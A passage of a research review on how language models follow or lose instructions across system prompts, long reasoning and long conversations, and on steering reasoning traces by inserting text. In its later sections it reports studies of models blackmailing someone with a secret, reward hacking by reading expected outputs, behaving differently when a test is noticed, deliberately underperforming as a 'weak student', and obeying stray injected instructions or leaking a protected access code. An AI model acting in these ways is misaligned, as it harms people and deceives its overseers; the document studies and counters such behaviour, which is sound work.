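| Stay on one subject | Off-topic questions refused | 33.1% | 46.5% | 59.2% |
| Stay on one subject | On-topic questions accepted | 88.8% | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| Adopt a persona's views | Steerability from one statement | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Act as a weak student | Mathematics problems solved | 91.0% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
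| Act as a strong student | Mathematics problems solved | 92.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| Write for a given age | Average distance from target grade level | 3.36 | 2.09 | 1.78 |

The best strength, α, depended on how far the task was from the default. Formatting rules, which rarely conflict with being helpful, worked best with α between 0.5 and 1. Refusing to help or pretending to be incapable needed values between 1 and 2. This fits the explanation, since a habitual token with a bigger lead takes a bigger shift to overcome.

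The gains on formatting were modest. At α = 1, strict accuracy rose by 8.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by 1 to 3 points in the other four models. The average gain works out to about 3 points, although the figure in the paper's text is 5.2. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than without amplification. Amplification also made the wording of the prompt matter less. Across five phrasings of the same formatting rules, strict accuracy in one model ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without amplification and from 65.0% to 68.6% with it.

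Restricting a model to one subject was harder than the headline results suggest. At α = 2, Llama-3.1-8B refused 80.7% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 17.9%, but it accepted only 43.9% of on-topic ones, down from 98.9%. In one place, the paper describes on-topic acceptance as stable, which its own results contradict. Dong and colleagues got better results with a more specific contrast, replacing the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers everything. At α = 3, Llama then accepted 96.2% of on-topic questions and refused 62.8% of off-topic ones, but it refused fewer than 5% of off-topic questions designed to trick it.

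Amplification did not entirely remove the default either. At α = 2, Qwen2.5-14B playing a six-year-old still wrote above a sixth-grade level, though the target was second grade.

The method roughly doubles the computation and needs the model's scores for all tokens, so in practice it is limited to open-weight models. All five models in the study were ordinary chat versions. Whether amplification would stop a reasoning trace from starting with "Okay" is untested.

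### Outweighed or never used

Comparing a model's predictions with and without an instruction can separate two kinds of failure. If the instruction makes compliant tokens more likely but the habitual token is still the most likely, the instruction affected the model but not enough to override the habit. If the probabilities don't change, the instruction had no effect at that point.

By this test, default openings outweighed the instructions in the traces that began with "Okay". The weak-student case looks similar, because amplification lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 91.0% to 11.0% without adding any information about how a weak student behaves. General damage to the model could explain some of that drop, but the same model still solved 75.5% of the problems at the same strength when told to be a strong student.

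Rana's failures are more mixed. In 40% of them, the ban lowered the forbidden word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough. In another 27%, the ban raised the probability, compared with only 13% of successes. The instruction was neither outweighed nor unused in that 27%, because it made the forbidden word more likely.

The remaining 33% showed little change in probability and look like bans that the model never used. Some may still have had a strong effect that wasn't enough to change the output, because a small change in probability can be a large change in odds. If a word's probability falls from 99.99% to 95%, it drops by only about 5 percentage points, but the odds of the model choosing something else rise more than 500-fold. The career agent's failure to challenge users is even harder to classify, because transcripts record only the tokens the model produced, not their probabilities.

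By convention, a system prompt takes priority over a user's message, but models are also trained to do what the user asks. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as writing in JSON and writing in plain prose. Every model followed a rule at least 94% of the time when it was the only one given. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting rules, the models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time.

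For Llama-3.1-8B, the model at 10%, a simple classifier could predict which side would win with 97% accuracy from the hidden states just before the answer began, compared with 80% from the type and wording of the rules alone. This shows that the outcome was largely settled before the first word, but not that the system prompt came close to winning. Activation steering provides better evidence for that. It raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% on four of the pairs, so the model could often follow the losing rule when steering changed its hidden states. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, also found that models represented conflicts between system and user internally but did not resolve them consistently.

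In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured influence more directly by deleting either the system prompt or the user's message and recording how much the model's prediction for the next token changed. When the two conflicted, the user's message often had more influence. The system prompt had less influence when the model disobeyed it than when the model obeyed, so these failures look like one instruction being outweighed by another.

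Their remedy applies a contrast like Dong and colleagues' only when a lower-priority message has more influence than a higher-priority one. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in conflicts from 23.2% to 51.4%. A specially worded system prompt instead lowered Llama's accuracy to 14.5%, but raised Qwen3-8B's from 26.8% to 38.2%. Stronger wording is therefore unreliable even when the model is already using the instruction.

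A reasoning model's trace also gives clues to why a prompt failed. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) used a grader model to sort failures by what the trace contained. Some traces left out or misstated the higher-priority instruction, which suggests that the model never used it. Others mentioned it but gave priority to the wrong instruction. In a third group, the model reached the right decision in its trace but broke the rule in its final answer. For example, one system prompt forbade revealing an access code. When the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode, the model noted the rule in its trace but included the access code in its answer.

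No single kind of failure dominated. When the conflicting instructions were close together, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly prioritized the wrong instruction on formatting rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety rules mostly came after it had made the correct decision in its trace. These failure labels are somewhat uncertain because a model can use an instruction without mentioning it, as the shifted probabilities behind "Okay" show.

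The models could often spot their own violations. Kariyappa and Suh had Gemma-4-31B-IT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 check separately for conflicts or violations, and the best form of this check cut failures on formatting rules by 81% to 99%. Most of these instructions were evidently available to the models, even when their first answers did not follow them.

Training can also make a model more likely to follow the higher-priority instruction when two conflict. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on instruction priority, almost never followed the lower-priority instruction once it had acknowledged a conflict, while some other models acknowledged conflicts and then chose inconsistently. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trained models on pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions in English. The models became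 better at resisting lower-priority instructions in all ten categories tested, and the improvement extended to other languages and subjects.

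## Do instructions lose force as reasoning and context grow longer?

Models often follow an instruction less reliably the farther it is from the text it governs. The size of this drop varies widely between models, and the number of tokens explains only part of it. Three kinds of length can separate an instruction from the text it governs, and many studies change more than one at once.

Suppose a user tells a model not to use commas. Different kinds of text could fill the same number of tokens between that instruction and the answer. The model might write 10,000 tokens of reasoning about the question. The user might paste in a 10,000-token report along with the question, written by someone else and probably full of commas. Or the two might exchange 30 messages, which would contain new requests and the model's earlier replies, including any that already broke the rule.

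### Longer reasoning before the answer

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with rules for the response. The problems range from GSM8K word problems to AIME competition problems. The 15 rules can all be checked by a program and include word limits, required keywords, a ban on commas and an exact closing phrase. Equal numbers of problems have one, two and three rules. The strict score is the share of responses that satisfy every rule, while a softer score gives the share of rules satisfied.

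None of the 23 open models did well. Qwen3-14B had the best strict score, at 50.7%, ahead of the larger Qwen3-32B (43.8%) and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (41.4%). These scores are now out of date, but the experiments on length are still informative.

Fu and colleagues first sorted responses into six groups by the length of the reasoning trace. In all three models they plotted, compliance fell as traces got longer. But this comparison mixes length with difficulty, because the groups with long traces probably contained more hard problems, and compliance was much higher on GSM8K than on the harder AIME.

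Their next experiment kept the problems the same and varied the length of the reasoning. Each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to end its trace, the researchers appended the word "Wait" to make it continue. On the GSM8K problems, the softer score fell steadily as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight. This is direct evidence that extra reasoning can reduce compliance, but it comes from one very small model. Forcing a model to continue eight more times after it has solved an easy problem may also produce confused text that an ordinary long trace would not contain.

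The researchers also trained this model further with reinforcement learning, using different limits on response length. Responses over the limit received no reward, so a tight limit taught the model to reason briefly.

| Longest response allowed in training | Strict compliance | Average mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1k tokens | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| 2k tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
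| 4k tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8k tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

Strict compliance rose slightly between the 2k and 4k limits, although the paper describes a consistent decline. The 1k and 8k models differ by only 20 problems out of 420.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that reasoning hurt compliance but its length hardly mattered. They tested 15 models on IFEval and ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions combine rules that depend on one another. Most were ordinary chat models, which answered once directly and once after being told to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning lowered nearly all their scores, and Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval. Models with built-in reasoning lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with its thinking mode on and 90.6% with it off, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without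 reasoning.

For each prompt, the researchers measured how much reasoning changed the score and compared that change with the number of reasoning tokens. They used each prompt as its own baseline so that prompts that were hard with or without reasoning could not create a false effect. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, so length accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in these changes.

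Both studies could be right. Many IFEval prompts ask for something simple, such as a name for a fashion company, and probably need little reasoning. MathIF allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response. Length may matter only once a trace runs to thousands of tokens, and the correlations probably include few traces that long.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the words in each prompt that stated a rule, then averaged the attention those words received while a model wrote its answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the rules usually received less attention after reasoning. The drop was larger on prompts where reasoning had made the answer worse, especially in the early and middle layers. Some drop is automatic, because reasoning adds tokens that share the attention. The larger drop on prompts with worse answers is better evidence that lost attention to the rules does harm, though it is still only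 a correlation.

They tried four remedies:

- **Worked examples in the prompt.** Results were mixed, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5% on IFEval.
- **Checking and revising the answer.** This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 57.7% to 74.3% on IFEval, above its 63.6% without reasoning. But it lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench.
- **Letting the model decide whether to reason.** This helped on ComplexBench, but models often chose to reason when it didn't help.
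- **Training a classifier to decide.** This helped nearly every model, but each one needed its own classifier. Llama-3-8B recovered from 59.0% to 69.7% on IFEval, still below its score with no reasoning at all.

Fu and colleagues instead shortened the distance between the rules and the answer by repeating the rules at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B's strict compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Because the rules now appeared twice, the gain might come from repetition as well as position.

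Overall scores don't seem to show much of the effect of reasoning. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compares Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off, using the same weights and prompts. Thinking lowered pass rates by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. It helped with rules that need planning, such as counts across the whole response, and hurt with rules about exact local form.

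Four models from another family, Hunyuan, showed the same pattern, although thinking moved their overall scores in the opposite direction. Thinking also changed the length of the final answers, and when Senthil Kumar compared answers of similar length, the loss on exact form was much smaller but did not disappear. The rules were grouped after the Qwen3 results were in, so the Hunyuan models are a better test of the grouping.

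Thinking can also help overall. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, tested 13 models and model settings on 600 business queries, with company rules on scope, format and tone. A grader model counted 1,202 violations by Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking and 1,094 with it, 9% fewer. Other results in the paper contradict its conclusion that thinking models consistently do better. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking had 731 violations and GPT-4.1 had 782, while DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, had 1,061.

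Neither of these 2026 studies varied trace length. CoT-Control came closer to doing so. Compliance fell as the same model was allowed to reason longer, but the rules applied to the trace itself.

### How attention dilution works

The usual explanation for the effect of length is attention dilution, meaning that an instruction gets a smaller share of attention as the context grows. If every token got equal attention, a 200-token instruction would get 10% of the total in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000. A model can compensate by giving the instruction's tokens higher attention scores.

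Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proves that this compensation has a limit. Most current models rescale the hidden state before each attention step, which, together with the fixed weights, puts a ceiling on the scores. If every score lies between −B and B, the share of attention that goes to a prompt of P tokens satisfies

share ≤ P · exp(2B) / n

where n is the number of tokens the model can attend to. The factor exp(2B) can be enormous, but it stays constant while n grows.

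The theorem extends this result from attention to hidden states. Take two different prompts, put exactly the same text after both, and compare the hidden states at the same point in that text. Any difference must come from the prompts. After t tokens of shared text, the difference at the final layer is at most

C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where P is the length of the longer prompt, L is the number of layers and C is a constant set by the model. The division by t reflects dilution of the prompt itself. The logarithm reflects an indirect route, in which early tokens of the text absorb something from the prompt and later tokens read it from them. Each layer after the first allows one more such relay. Powers of a logarithm eventually grow more slowly than t, so the difference still shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that hidden states stay clear of zero before rescaling, which Xiang checked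 on sample texts but did not prove for all texts.

The name comes from the physics of black holes, which retain almost nothing about the matter that formed them. The theorem is "conditional" because it holds the text fixed. In ordinary use, the prompt shapes the text, which then influences what the model writes next. A model told to write in French keeps writing French partly because the text so far is in French, much as a reasoning trace continues the pattern of its opening tokens. In small tests, a classifier reading only the generated text could identify the prompt's language after 512 tokens with 81% to 84% accuracy, but it could no longer detect a changed detail or a paraphrase.

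The theorem sets no useful limit for contexts of practical length. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the constant is so large that the bound becomes informative only after hundreds of millions of tokens. In trained models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the measured difference between prompts shrank roughly as t to the power −0.55 to −0.7 beyond the first layers. At −0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. The difference shrank more slowly in untrained versions, so training had sped up the decline. These measurements covered at most 2,048 tokens, in models without instruction training.

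To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang offset the dilution by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens. The bonus grew with the logarithm of the context length, which exactly cancels dilution when attention is otherwise equal across tokens. In trained Pythia-160m, this reduced the rate of decay at layer 11 from 0.65 to 0.25. As a control, Xiang applied the same bonus to the opening of the shared text, which reduced the rate only to 0.53. Tuning the prompt bonus separately for each attention head removed the decay almost entirely.

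The text and its length stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the fading in this model depends on dilution. But the interventions also made the model worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity, which rose by 16% with the simple bonus and by at least 140% with the tuned one.

Xiang also tested behaviour, because a model may still follow an instruction after the hidden state fades. With a system prompt to answer only in French, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct stayed in French for all 2,048 tokens in 31% of samples. A bonus at half strength raised this to 94%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figure rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to at least 56%.

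For that larger model, a constant bonus of the same average size kept the text in French just as well as one that grew with the context. If the growing context were the main problem, the growing bonus should have worked better, so this result counts against dilution as the explanation. Extra attention helps a model follow an instruction, but that doesn't show that dilution caused the original failure.

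Xiang also warns that attention weights are a poor guide to how information flows. Trained models put much of their attention on a few tokens, often the first in the context, that carry no information specific to the prompt. In Pythia-160m, attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's influence faded, but only during a short period early in training. *When Thinking Fails* averages its attention measurements over all layers or over all attention heads in a layer, so shifts in attention to such tokens could affect the results. The measurements are therefore weak evidence about why reasoning led a model to break a rule.

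### Longer conversations

Researchers first studied dilution as a cause of disobedience in chatbots. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that chatbots follow a system prompt less closely within a few rounds of dialogue. According to Xiang, they attributed this drift to attention decay and proposed split-softmax, a remedy that increases attention to the system prompt.

Newer models still drift, at very different rates. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), which concerns whether models hold on to an established state during a long dialogue, gives these retention rates for 40 scenarios:

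| Model | Turn 20 | Turn 30 | Turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 97.5% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% | 40% | 32.5% |

Each scenario is worth 2.5 points, so between turns 20 and 50 DeepSeek's model lost two scenarios, GPT-5.4 lost four and Gemini lost six. Most of Gemini's failures had already happened by turn 20, so it seems to have struggled with the task from early on rather than declined gradually. The paper labels 91.3% of the failures at turns 30 to 50 "integrity failures" and connects them with a gap between recall and compliance, which suggests that models often failed to comply with something they could still remember. Cheng rated Gemini 3.1 Pro best at controlling its reasoning trace, so doing well with long reasoning may not predict doing well in long conversations.

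*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark with conversations of up to 50 turns, also shows a steady decline in how well models follow a lasting instruction. A Gemini model's accuracy fell by up to 12% over the conversation in three of the settings, though it was still fairly high at turn 50. Models tended to recover their initial performance when the user replaced old instructions with new ones, even though the conversation was longer by then.

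Total length can't explain that recovery, because if attention were spread equally, a new instruction would get the same share as an old one of the same size. The instruction's age, or the text that has followed it, must matter as well. Models also did worse when instructions accumulated over the conversation than when they all came at once.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, report a much larger effect in Mistral-7B, an older model. On one task, it was right 63% of the time when a single message contained all the rules and information, and 5% of the time when they arrived over several turns. The extra turns added some text, but the model also had to put the parts together itself, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

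Despite its name, the paper's remedy changes the model's input, not its attention weights. A small classifier identifies standing instructions, and the system puts them at the front of the context for every reply. The system includes earlier exchanges in full, compresses them or omits them, depending on their relevance to the current question. This raised accuracy on the spread-out task from 5% to 51%.

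The classifier is essential because standing instructions are often unrelated to the current topic. On a separate test of lasting instructions, Mistral-7B scored 5.76 for adherence with the full history, 1.95 when the system selected past exchanges by relevance alone, and 8.18 when it also protected the instructions.

*FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which users request changes to a website over several turns, helps separate the effect of context length from that of the number of turns. Its contexts can exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did well in the early turns and much worse later. On a subset of 12 dialogues, cutting the context to as little as 10,000 tokens improved Claude's results, so length was part of its problem, but the results were still well below those for a single turn. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled long contexts better but still had trouble with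 forgetting across turns.

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) found almost no decay over a much longer conversation. The researchers gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules, such as a project's code name. Every later turn added 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. The DeepSeek model retained all 12 for 200 turns, and GPT-4o did so until the researchers stopped its run at turn 142, after at least 56,000 words of distracting text. When the user tried to change the project's name, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

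These models could retrieve facts from far back in a noisy context. But the test made retention easier than it would be for a style rule that the user states once and never repeats, such as a ban on commas. Every turn asked for a summary or an answer that depended on the facts, and GPT-4o often repeated them word for word. Each summary put a new copy near the end of the context, so the model didn't have to rely on the original.

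Long contexts weren't necessary for failure, either. In another of Ma and Liu's tests, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when the prompt asked for 1,000.

### Dilution and its rivals

If added text weakens a prompt only by diluting it, texts of equal length should weaken it equally, whereas distraction would also depend on their content. Xiang tested this by following prompts with either ordinary passages or the same length of similar sentences in random order. In the last layer of trained Pythia-1b, the prompt faded at an average rate of 0.58 with ordinary passages and 0.47 with randomly ordered sentences, so the amount of text alone did not determine how fast it faded. Coherent text may displace the prompt by giving the model something relevant to attend to, but this explanation is untested.

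A model's own replies can also make it follow instructions less well. Hong and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's adherence score rose from 6.63 to 7.89 when their system discarded all the model's past replies instead of keeping them. Discarding replies also shortens the context, so dilution could explain part of the gain. But dilution is a poor explanation for the paper's opening example, in which a model told to begin every reply with the letter "o" does so for the first question but fails on the second, when the conversation is still short.

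Reasoning can cause a similar problem by focusing a model on the content of its answer. Li and colleagues read through the cases in which reasoning changed the outcome. In some, the model concentrated on content and overlooked a simple rule, such as a word limit. In others, it broke a rule by adding something helpful, like an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language. A shorter trace would not necessarily prevent either mistake.

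Task difficulty can't explain every effect of length, because a few experiments varied length on the same tasks. Fu and colleagues did this by adding "Wait", and *FronTalk* by cutting the context. Both found that more text made results worse, but Fu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and *FronTalk* used 12 dialogues. Xiang's comparisons of hidden states also held the text fixed, but they measured a prompt's influence, not compliance. The reinforcement learning runs with different length limits used the same test problems, but they changed the model's weights as well as the length of its reasoning.

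Training may therefore be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B and trained it for mathematics in several ways, none of which rewarded it for following a user's rules:

| Training | Strict compliance | Average mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating long, correct traces from QwQ-32B | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 10.5% | 28.4% |
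| The same, with a small reward for using thinking markers | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced compliance with instructions, and training models to imitate long reasoning traces reduced it more. Adding a small reward for using thinking markers prevented most of the loss from reinforcement learning, even though the test's rules did not include using those markers. The same reward made almost no difference in two models already specialised for mathematics.

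The effects of training and length are hard to separate here because imitating long traces teaches a model to write them. But training does not always reduce compliance. GPT-6 Astra's compliance in its trace rose during reinforcement learning. The losses in the 2025 models may come more from how developers trained them than from a fixed limit on how long a model can keep following an instruction.

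## Does an instruction work better inside the reasoning than in the prompt?

An instruction usually works better inside the reasoning than in the prompt, but the advantage is small once the prompt also repeats the rule. In the main experiments, on six open reasoning models, a second copy of a formatting rule worked about one percentage point better in the reasoning trace than in the prompt, and the difference was about two points for resisting stray instructions. Some larger gains came from using both places, repeating the text during the reasoning, or having software choose the wording.

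### The same sentence in two places

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, from March 2025, calls its form of mid-reasoning insertion Thinking Intervention. Its trigger-watching program applies one rule at every step:

r ← r + v, if r ends with a trigger string

r ← r + LM(x, r), otherwise

Here x is the prompt, r is the trace so far, v is the chosen sentence and LM(x, r) is the model's next token. The program only matches text, so it adds almost no computation, but it can't detect whether the reasoning has gone wrong.

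For IFEval, GPT-4o wrote a reminder of the rules in each request. The researchers added this reminder to the prompt, inserted it at the start of the trace in the first person, or did both. These are the shares of prompts for which the response met every rule:

| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in prompt | Sentence in trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
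| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4% | 72.8% | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6% | 62.8% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| Average | 68.6% | 72.6% | 73.6% | 74.3% |

The paper emphasises that insertion scored 3 to 6.7 points higher than a plain prompt in its four main models. But adding a reminder to the prompt achieved about four-fifths of the average gain, and in R1-Llama-70B it did better than insertion. One point on this test is about five prompts, and each model answered each prompt only once, so differences of a point or two could easily be noise.

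Insertion did more for instruction priority, which the researchers tested with SEP's hidden stray instructions. In one example, the task is to summarise meeting notes that contain the line "Tell me what a book is primarily made of". The inserted sentence committed the model to following instructions in the task section and none in the data. These are the shares of stray instructions that each model ignored:

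| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in prompt | Sentence in trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 44.8% | 48.0% | 53.8% | 57.0% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 34.2% | 50.4% | 52.8% | 65.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 46.1% | 47.9% | 56.2% |

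A reminder alone again achieved most of the gain that insertion did. In R1-Qwen-32B, it added 11.4 points, compared with 15.4 for insertion. Combining the two gave the sum of their gains, unlike on IFEval. On average, the reminder added 8 points, the inserted sentence 10, and both together 18.

The models still followed extra requests that were part of the task. When the researchers moved the stray instruction into the task section, where the model was supposed to follow it, R1-Qwen-32B did so 91.6% of the time with the inserted sentence and 92.8% without it. Quality scores for the main task changed by at most 1.5 points out of 100 in any model.

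The instructions in both tests concern the final answer. In the paper's one test of an instruction about the trace itself, models were told to solve mathematics problems "without thinking too much". R1-Qwen-32B averaged 3,101 tokens of reasoning with a plain prompt, 2,718 with the instruction in the prompt, 2,388 with it in the trace and 1,891 with it in both. Its accuracy stayed between 89.4% and 90.8%. QwQ-32B used fewer tokens with the instruction in the prompt (3,454) than with it in the trace (3,781), so which place works better depends on the model.

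### Why the start of the trace worked best

The researchers inserted the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" at different positions in R1-Qwen-32B's reasoning trace, with a safety reminder already in the prompt. They tested the model on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. With the sentence at the start of the trace, the model refused about 70% of unsafe requests and answered about 96% of safe ones. With the sentence later in the trace, it refused about 50% of unsafe requests and answered about 98% of safe ones. On a second set of unsafe requests, moving the sentence from the start to the middle or end lowered the refusal rate by 10 to 20 percentage points.

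The researchers suggest that a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has run. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) found a similar pattern in problem solving. Given eight new attempts at problems it had failed four times, a model solved 18.1% of them by itself. Inserting 8 to 32 tokens from another model at position 50 raised this to 23.2–26.6%, and early insertions helped most.

The best position is less clear for formatting rules, since Fu and colleagues raised compliance by repeating the rules at the end of the trace. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model decides whether to refuse as it reasons, so a sentence at the end may come after the decision, whereas it applies a ban on commas only when it writes the answer, so a late reminder can still work. Nobody has compared early and late insertion for both refusal and formatting in the same model.

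A longer safety sentence, which also told the model to check whether the request was dangerous, raised refusals of unsafe requests by about 10 points but reduced answers to safe ones by more than 10. The extra instruction may explain this change more than the length does. Writing the sentence in the second person ("You are a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant") instead of the first changed the XSTest results by less than 3 points, and in one example the model began with "You can't comply with this request" and then switched back to "I". Having a smaller model rewrite the trace for safety usually worked no better than the fixed sentence and took more compute.

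According to *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, an instruction works better inside the reasoning because the model gives it more attention there. In a case study, R1-Qwen-14B answered a question about making a weapon when the prompt included "You are a safe assistant", but refused when its reasoning began with "I am a safe assistant". The later reasoning gave more attention to the inserted sentence than to the one in the prompt.

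This is weak evidence, because it covers one question, one model and only the last layer. The two traces also differed greatly in length. The refusal trace was only a few sentences long, so the inserted sentence made up much of it and would have received a larger share of attention anyway.

Attention dilution probably doesn't explain the difference either, because the end of the prompt and the start of the trace are only a few tokens apart. More likely, a trace tends to continue the pattern of its opening tokens. In the safety and priority tests, the inserted text began with "Okay", as these models' traces often do, so the gains can't come from replacing that word. But the next few words stated the rule, and the rest of the trace could continue from them.

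### One sentence or many

A 2026 comparison of methods for "thought editing", or changing a trace as the model writes it, found that repetition worked well. It tested three methods:

- **Random insertion** added a fixed steering text at random points, on average once every tenth of the trace.
- **Targeted substitution** watched for warning phrases, cut the trace where one appeared, and put a fixed replacement there.
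- **Resampling** watched for the same phrases but had the model rewrite the passage, up to ten times, until the phrase was gone.

Three of the settings involved unwanted behaviour that can develop during reasoning. In the blackmail setting, DeepSeek-R1 acted as an agent that could use someone's secret against them, and the warning phrases included "leverage" and "pressure". In the evaluation-awareness setting, developers had trained a model to write code differently when it noticed signs of a test. The third setting was reward hacking, where a model gets a good score without doing the task properly, for example by looking up the expected output.

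Random insertion generally worked best, except on reward hacking, where targeted substitution did better, perhaps because words like "cheat" and the name of the file with the expected output are unusually reliable warning signs. Resampling did little in any setting, since the model tended to express the same plan another way. The exact spacing of the random insertions made little difference in the blackmail setting.

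The researchers then added a steering line to the prompt and refined it over a few rounds, running each candidate about five times, keeping the best and writing new variants. Editing the trace still worked better than the best prompt they found. But results from about five runs are noisy, so a more thorough search might have narrowed the gap.

The success of repeated insertion is consistent with the earlier result that a single sentence works best at the start. The 2025 experiments moved one sentence between positions, while random insertion added the same text many times, often including once near the start. The studies also tested different behaviours. A model can recognise an unsafe request from its first sentence, but an agent has to find a secret before it can plan blackmail, and by then an opening sentence may be far back in the trace. Neither study compared one early insertion with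 several spread-out ones on the same task, which would test the difference directly.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) also studied blackmail, and its results disagree more sharply. It inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the traces of four reasoning models. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed. Sentences that the model itself produced at the insertion point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail.

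The handwritten sentences shifted the model's immediate plan in 64.7% of cases, almost as often as the model's own sentences did (67.4%). The final outcome still barely changed, so the model must often have returned to its original plan.

That may explain why repetition helps. Macar and colleagues inserted one sentence, which the model could overcome, while random insertion repeated the steering text. The two studies also resampled for different purposes. Macar and colleagues generated many candidate sentences and kept those with a chosen meaning, such as doubt. The 2026 comparison resampled only to remove unwanted phrases, so the new passage didn't need a particular meaning. Its poor result for resampling is therefore not evidence against choosing a model's own sentences by meaning.

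### Searching for opening text

People wrote most of the inserted sentences described so far, or had a model generate them from a simple template. *ThinkPilot* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for good ones. The method starts with a set of candidate openings, such as "Okay, let's think concisely", and scores each by how well the reasoning model does on a task when its trace begins that way. A language model then combines the best candidates and writes variations on others. The method repeats these steps with the new candidates until the scores stop improving or the search reaches a set limit.

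The variations are based on six reasoning behaviours, including planning, recalling knowledge and managing uncertainty. For each chosen opening, the language model writes one version that encourages a behaviour more and one that encourages it less.

ThinkPilot raised R1-Qwen-32B's score on IFEval from 75.4% to 81.8%. The ThinkPilot paper lists a score of 77.1% for Thinking Intervention on the same model, but that figure comes from the 2025 Thinking Intervention paper, where the model scored only 70.4% with a plain prompt. Relative to their own baselines, ThinkPilot added 6.4 points and Thinking Intervention added 6.7. On QwQ-32B, they added 1.6 and 3.0 points respectively. For simple formatting rules, these results give little reason to prefer ThinkPilot's search over Thinking Intervention.

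The gains were larger on MultiChallenge, which tests whether models carry instructions and information through a conversation. R1-Qwen-32B rose from 25.1% to 48.8%, QwQ-32B from 35.6% to 47.5% and Qwen3-8B from 22.4% to 30.1%. The paper has no result for an optimised prompt on this test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required putting the text in the trace.

The list of behaviours mattered more than the search. With QwQ-32B, searching without the list raised the score only from 35.6% to 37.0%. Using just the behaviours common in the best openings for this task raised it to 47.5%, while using the other behaviours lowered it to 30.6%, which is worse than using no opening.

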